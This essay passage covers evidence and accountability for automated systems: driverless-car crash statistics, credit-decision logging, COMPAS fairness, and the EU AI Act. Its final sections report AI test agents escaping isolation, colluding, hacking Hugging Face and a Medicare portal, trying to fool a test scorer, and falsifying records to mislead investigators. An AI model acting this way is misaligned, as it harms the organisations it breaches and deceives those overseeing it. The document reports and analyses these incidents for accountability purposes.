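The developers Stilgoe interviewed disagreed about what accident-free miles prove. The best-known figure, 275 million miles, comes from a 2016 calculation by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. At the time, road crashes in the United States killed about 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven.

Suppose driverless cars are exactly that dangerous. If r is the death rate per mile and n is the number of miles, the expected number of deaths is rn, and the probability of no deaths at all is e^(−rn). To be 95 per cent confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, researchers need a distance so long that cars with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of completing it without killing anyone:

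e^(−rn) = 0.05

n = −ln(0.05) / r = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover 275 million miles. If they had one crash that killed one person, the same reasoning would require about 435 million miles. Even cars twice as safe as human drivers would have only a 22 per cent chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The calculation also assumes that the death rate stays constant, although companies keep changing the software.

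Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven almost that far. Its figures for five areas total 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. These miles are not equivalent to the RAND test, because Waymo operates in a few cities, while the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles covers every kind of road in the country.

Crashes that injure people are much more common than fatal ones, so they provide evidence sooner. Waymo says its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a reduction of 95 per cent. That implies about three crashes instead of 58. It also reports 82 per cent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated, which implies about 78 instead of 435. Luck cannot plausibly explain differences that large, but a badly chosen comparison could.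 Waymo did this analysis itself, including the estimate for human drivers.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, reported in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* that Waymo's cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles. The researchers had to decide which crashes to count, because companies report minor bumps that a human driver would never mention to the police. Waymo had earlier found that 45 per cent of its reported crashes, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists, changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The institute's researchers judged that only 22 per cent of 736 crashes involving automated cars from several companies were serious enough for a police report, and a stricter or looser judgement would have changed the result.

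The study could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company's mileage was available. It counted 50 reportable crashes by Cruise, another driverless taxi company, but without Cruise's mileage nobody can say whether 50 was a lot.

The two analyses are good evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do where the company operates. They do not cover other companies' cars or explain any particular crash.

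### What an average can hide

A low overall crash rate could hide a high rate for cyclists. Waymo's researchers therefore published a peer-reviewed study of 56 million miles that examined different kinds of crash separately. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the cars had 96 per cent fewer crashes at intersections than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer with pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists and motorcyclists.

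Dividing the data in this way leaves fewer cases in each category. Suppose the bank runs its system on 5,000 old files from borrowers who repaid, and the system would have refused none of them. By the RAND formula, the bank can be 95 per cent confident that the system wrongly refuses fewer than 0.06 per cent of such borrowers. If only 50 of those files belong to self-employed carpenters, the limit for carpenters alone is about 6 per cent. The bank would need more carpenters' files to estimate their rate more precisely.

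An audit by group can also reveal a choice that the designers made without discussing it. Kroll describes ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, the program used in the Loomis case. Among people whom the police did not arrest again, the program had rated black people as high risk nearly twice as often as white people. Yet its designers had wanted a score to mean the same risk for everyone. An invented example shows how both can be true:

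| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Rated high risk | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, arrested again | 300 (60%) | 120 (60%) |
| Rated low risk | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, arrested again | 100 (20%) | 160 (20%) |
| Not arrested again | 600 | 720 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A high rating means a 60 per cent chance of another arrest in both groups. But among people who are not arrested again, those in Group A are three times as likely as those in the other group to have received a high rating, because the police rearrest a larger share of Group A. The program cannot avoid this as long as the ratings mean the same thing in both groups and the rearrest rates differ. Its designers had to decide which kind of fairness mattered more, and a court or parliament can ask them to defend that decision without knowing how the program calculates a score.

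### What to record

Suppose the carpenter complains eight months after the refusal. By then the vendor has updated the system twice, and the credit bureau has corrected her file. The bank can replay the original decision only if it kept four things:

| Record | What the bank should keep | What it allows someone to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The weights, settings and instructions in use that day | Whether the system has changed since |
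| Input | Every figure and document that the system received, including data from outside | Whether any of it was wrong |
| Output | The score, the cut-off and any text that the system produced | Whether the refusal letter matches it |
| Human action | Who reviewed the case, what they saw, how long they took and what they changed | Whether anyone exercised judgement |

Replaying the decision on the version of the system that refused the person, rather than a later one, would only produce the same refusal. But engineers could then change one input at a time to find what would have led that version to a different decision.

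Kroll says engineers can make any system reproducible, even one that uses random numbers, and he considers it malpractice not to when it matters. This is harder if the bank rents a language model from another company. These models' output is usually partly random, so the bank would need to save the random numbers as well, or run the file many times and count the refusals. The supplier may also have withdrawn the old version.

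The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically. This duty and the Act's duty of human oversight now start in December 2027 for credit systems and in August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices. Makers and users must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Banks must keep them with the records that financial law already requires, but a benefits agency might lawfully delete its logs before a claimant complains.

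The Act lists the contents of a log in detail only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it searched, what input produced a match and who checked the result. For credit systems, the Act states what logs are for but leaves most of their contents to the maker, so a bank could comply with the law and still be unable to replay a decision.

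Makers must also keep technical documents on a system's design, data and testing for ten years. These would answer many of Kroll's questions, but the maker has to provide them to the authorities, not to the bank. The bank receives instructions that describe the system's general accuracy and known risks, but it does not receive the weights or other lenders' complaints. If the system runs on the vendor's computers, the vendor may control most of the logs too. The bank therefore has the least evidence of the companies involved, even though it is the one that receives the carpenter's complaint.

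### Investigating without assigning blame

Air accident investigators have long worked with missing evidence. Under international aviation rules, their only purpose is to prevent further accidents, and they do not assign blame or liability. The US National Transportation Safety Board works this way. It can compel people to hand over evidence. It asks manufacturers for experts but keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. Nobody can use the board's conclusions about the cause in lawsuits for damages, although the facts its staff gathered may be admissible.

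An engineer who made a mistake is more likely to admit it if her employer will not lose a lawsuit as a result. The board can also name several causes without choosing a culprit, and it can recommend changes even when part of the cause is unknown, as it did after the crash at Williston. Victims still need courts for compensation and punishment, and those courts may reach a narrower conclusion than the board, as happened in the Tempe case.

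In July 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, proposed something similar for AI agents. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log every case in which agents clearly violate their developers' and users' intentions, and to have the most serious cases investigated in depth. METR made the proposal after an attack that soon became a test case for it.

### Why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face

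That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not told them to. They were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can exploit flaws in software, in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. But about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

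The first explanation for the attack, which Fortune (2026) reported in July, was that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation in its technical report of 26 August, writing that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". On the same day, two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published a different account. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the attack "seemed primarily motivated" by a wish to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

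Many agents could already produce the answers the test required. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them, so they were looking for a way to fool it. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) adds that some agents gave other reasons for joining, such as finding solutions to particular tasks. The two accounts are compatible, but their difference in emphasis matters for prevention. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could reduce the risk by keeping answers off the internet, but that would not stop an agent that already had an answer and wanted to fool the scorer.

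OpenAI also looked at what had encouraged the behaviour. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the test's 898 tasks, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to join in. In earlier training, some agents had earned rewards for getting around restrictions, which would have made them more likely to try it again. After the attack, OpenAI tested how often a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. This experiment is stronger evidence than the agents' stated reasons because OpenAI changed the conditions and observed the result, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

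The evidence about motives came mainly from the agents' own text. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, including chains of thought, and 1.2 million entries from where the agents exchanged messages and files. Chains of thought often leave out what influenced a model, but these agents wrote openly about cheating and showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even while they tried to falsify other records. The text is therefore more believable than a respectable excuse would be, but it does not prove that the agents had no other reasons.

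The investigators could not read all the material in their six days at OpenAI, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had produced about 5 per cent of the activity under investigation. They caught it making mistakes and favouring the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. About 7 per cent of the transcripts contained false entries planted by those agents. The entries the investigators found were all small and obvious, but they said they might have missed others.

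They also could not query the model behind the other 95 per cent of the activity, because OpenAI had blocked access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant they could not rerun the model with solvable tasks to see whether it still tried to cheat. They said they were less confident about this incident than about simpler ones.

The investigators had much less freedom than an accident board, which would have chosen its own questions without needing the company's permission. They agreed seven questions with OpenAI, and these did not cover its safeguards or how the behaviour had arisen in training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and it removed some details about how the main model had been trained. The investigators took no payment, but for the analysis they used free access to OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000.

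OpenAI's conduct before the attack is easier to judge. By its own account, one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages and gaining forbidden internet access. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After a related failure in early July, the company made some repairs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and the new intrusion began within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some could have led to an earlier response. Kroll's argument is convincing here because a forum can ask why OpenAI restarted the tests without first establishing what the agents were trying to do.

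### OpenAI before the Australian parliament

After the attack, OpenAI searched its records for similar incidents and found one in Australia. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an agent researching medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen any patient's records.

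Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from government documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

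Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. A parliamentary committee was already studying AI, and its chair called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to appear, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened the hearing in Sydney on 6 October with an apology.

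The questions reported from the hearing were mostly about the company's conduct. Kwon said OpenAI had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it should have told those affected even with partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that when he was asked why nobody had contacted ministers, he said staff had treated the breach as a technical matter. The committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the incident "utterly unacceptable". OpenAI had therefore explained itself, answered questions and received a judgement, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires, although nobody had fully explained why the agent broke in.

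The committee depended heavily on what OpenAI chose to disclose. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* says Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if the company had not reported it. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar case in Australia, but the committee had no reported way to check this.

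In response, OpenAI promised to notify affected organisations immediately and to monitor its models in real time during training. KBC reports that OpenAI told the state of New South Wales about another breach within 48 hours. The federal government set up a taskforce, ordered a rapid review and considered whether OpenAI had broken the law. In November, at a senator's request, a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which showed delays by both the government and OpenAI. By December the government was planning an AI safety law for 2027.

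It was also considering whether to make companies report such breaches, which OpenAI said it would welcome. The EU's AI Act offers one model, though it would not have covered this agent. Under the Act, makers of high-risk systems will generally have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, and they can submit an incomplete report first. If a similar 15-day limit had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email.
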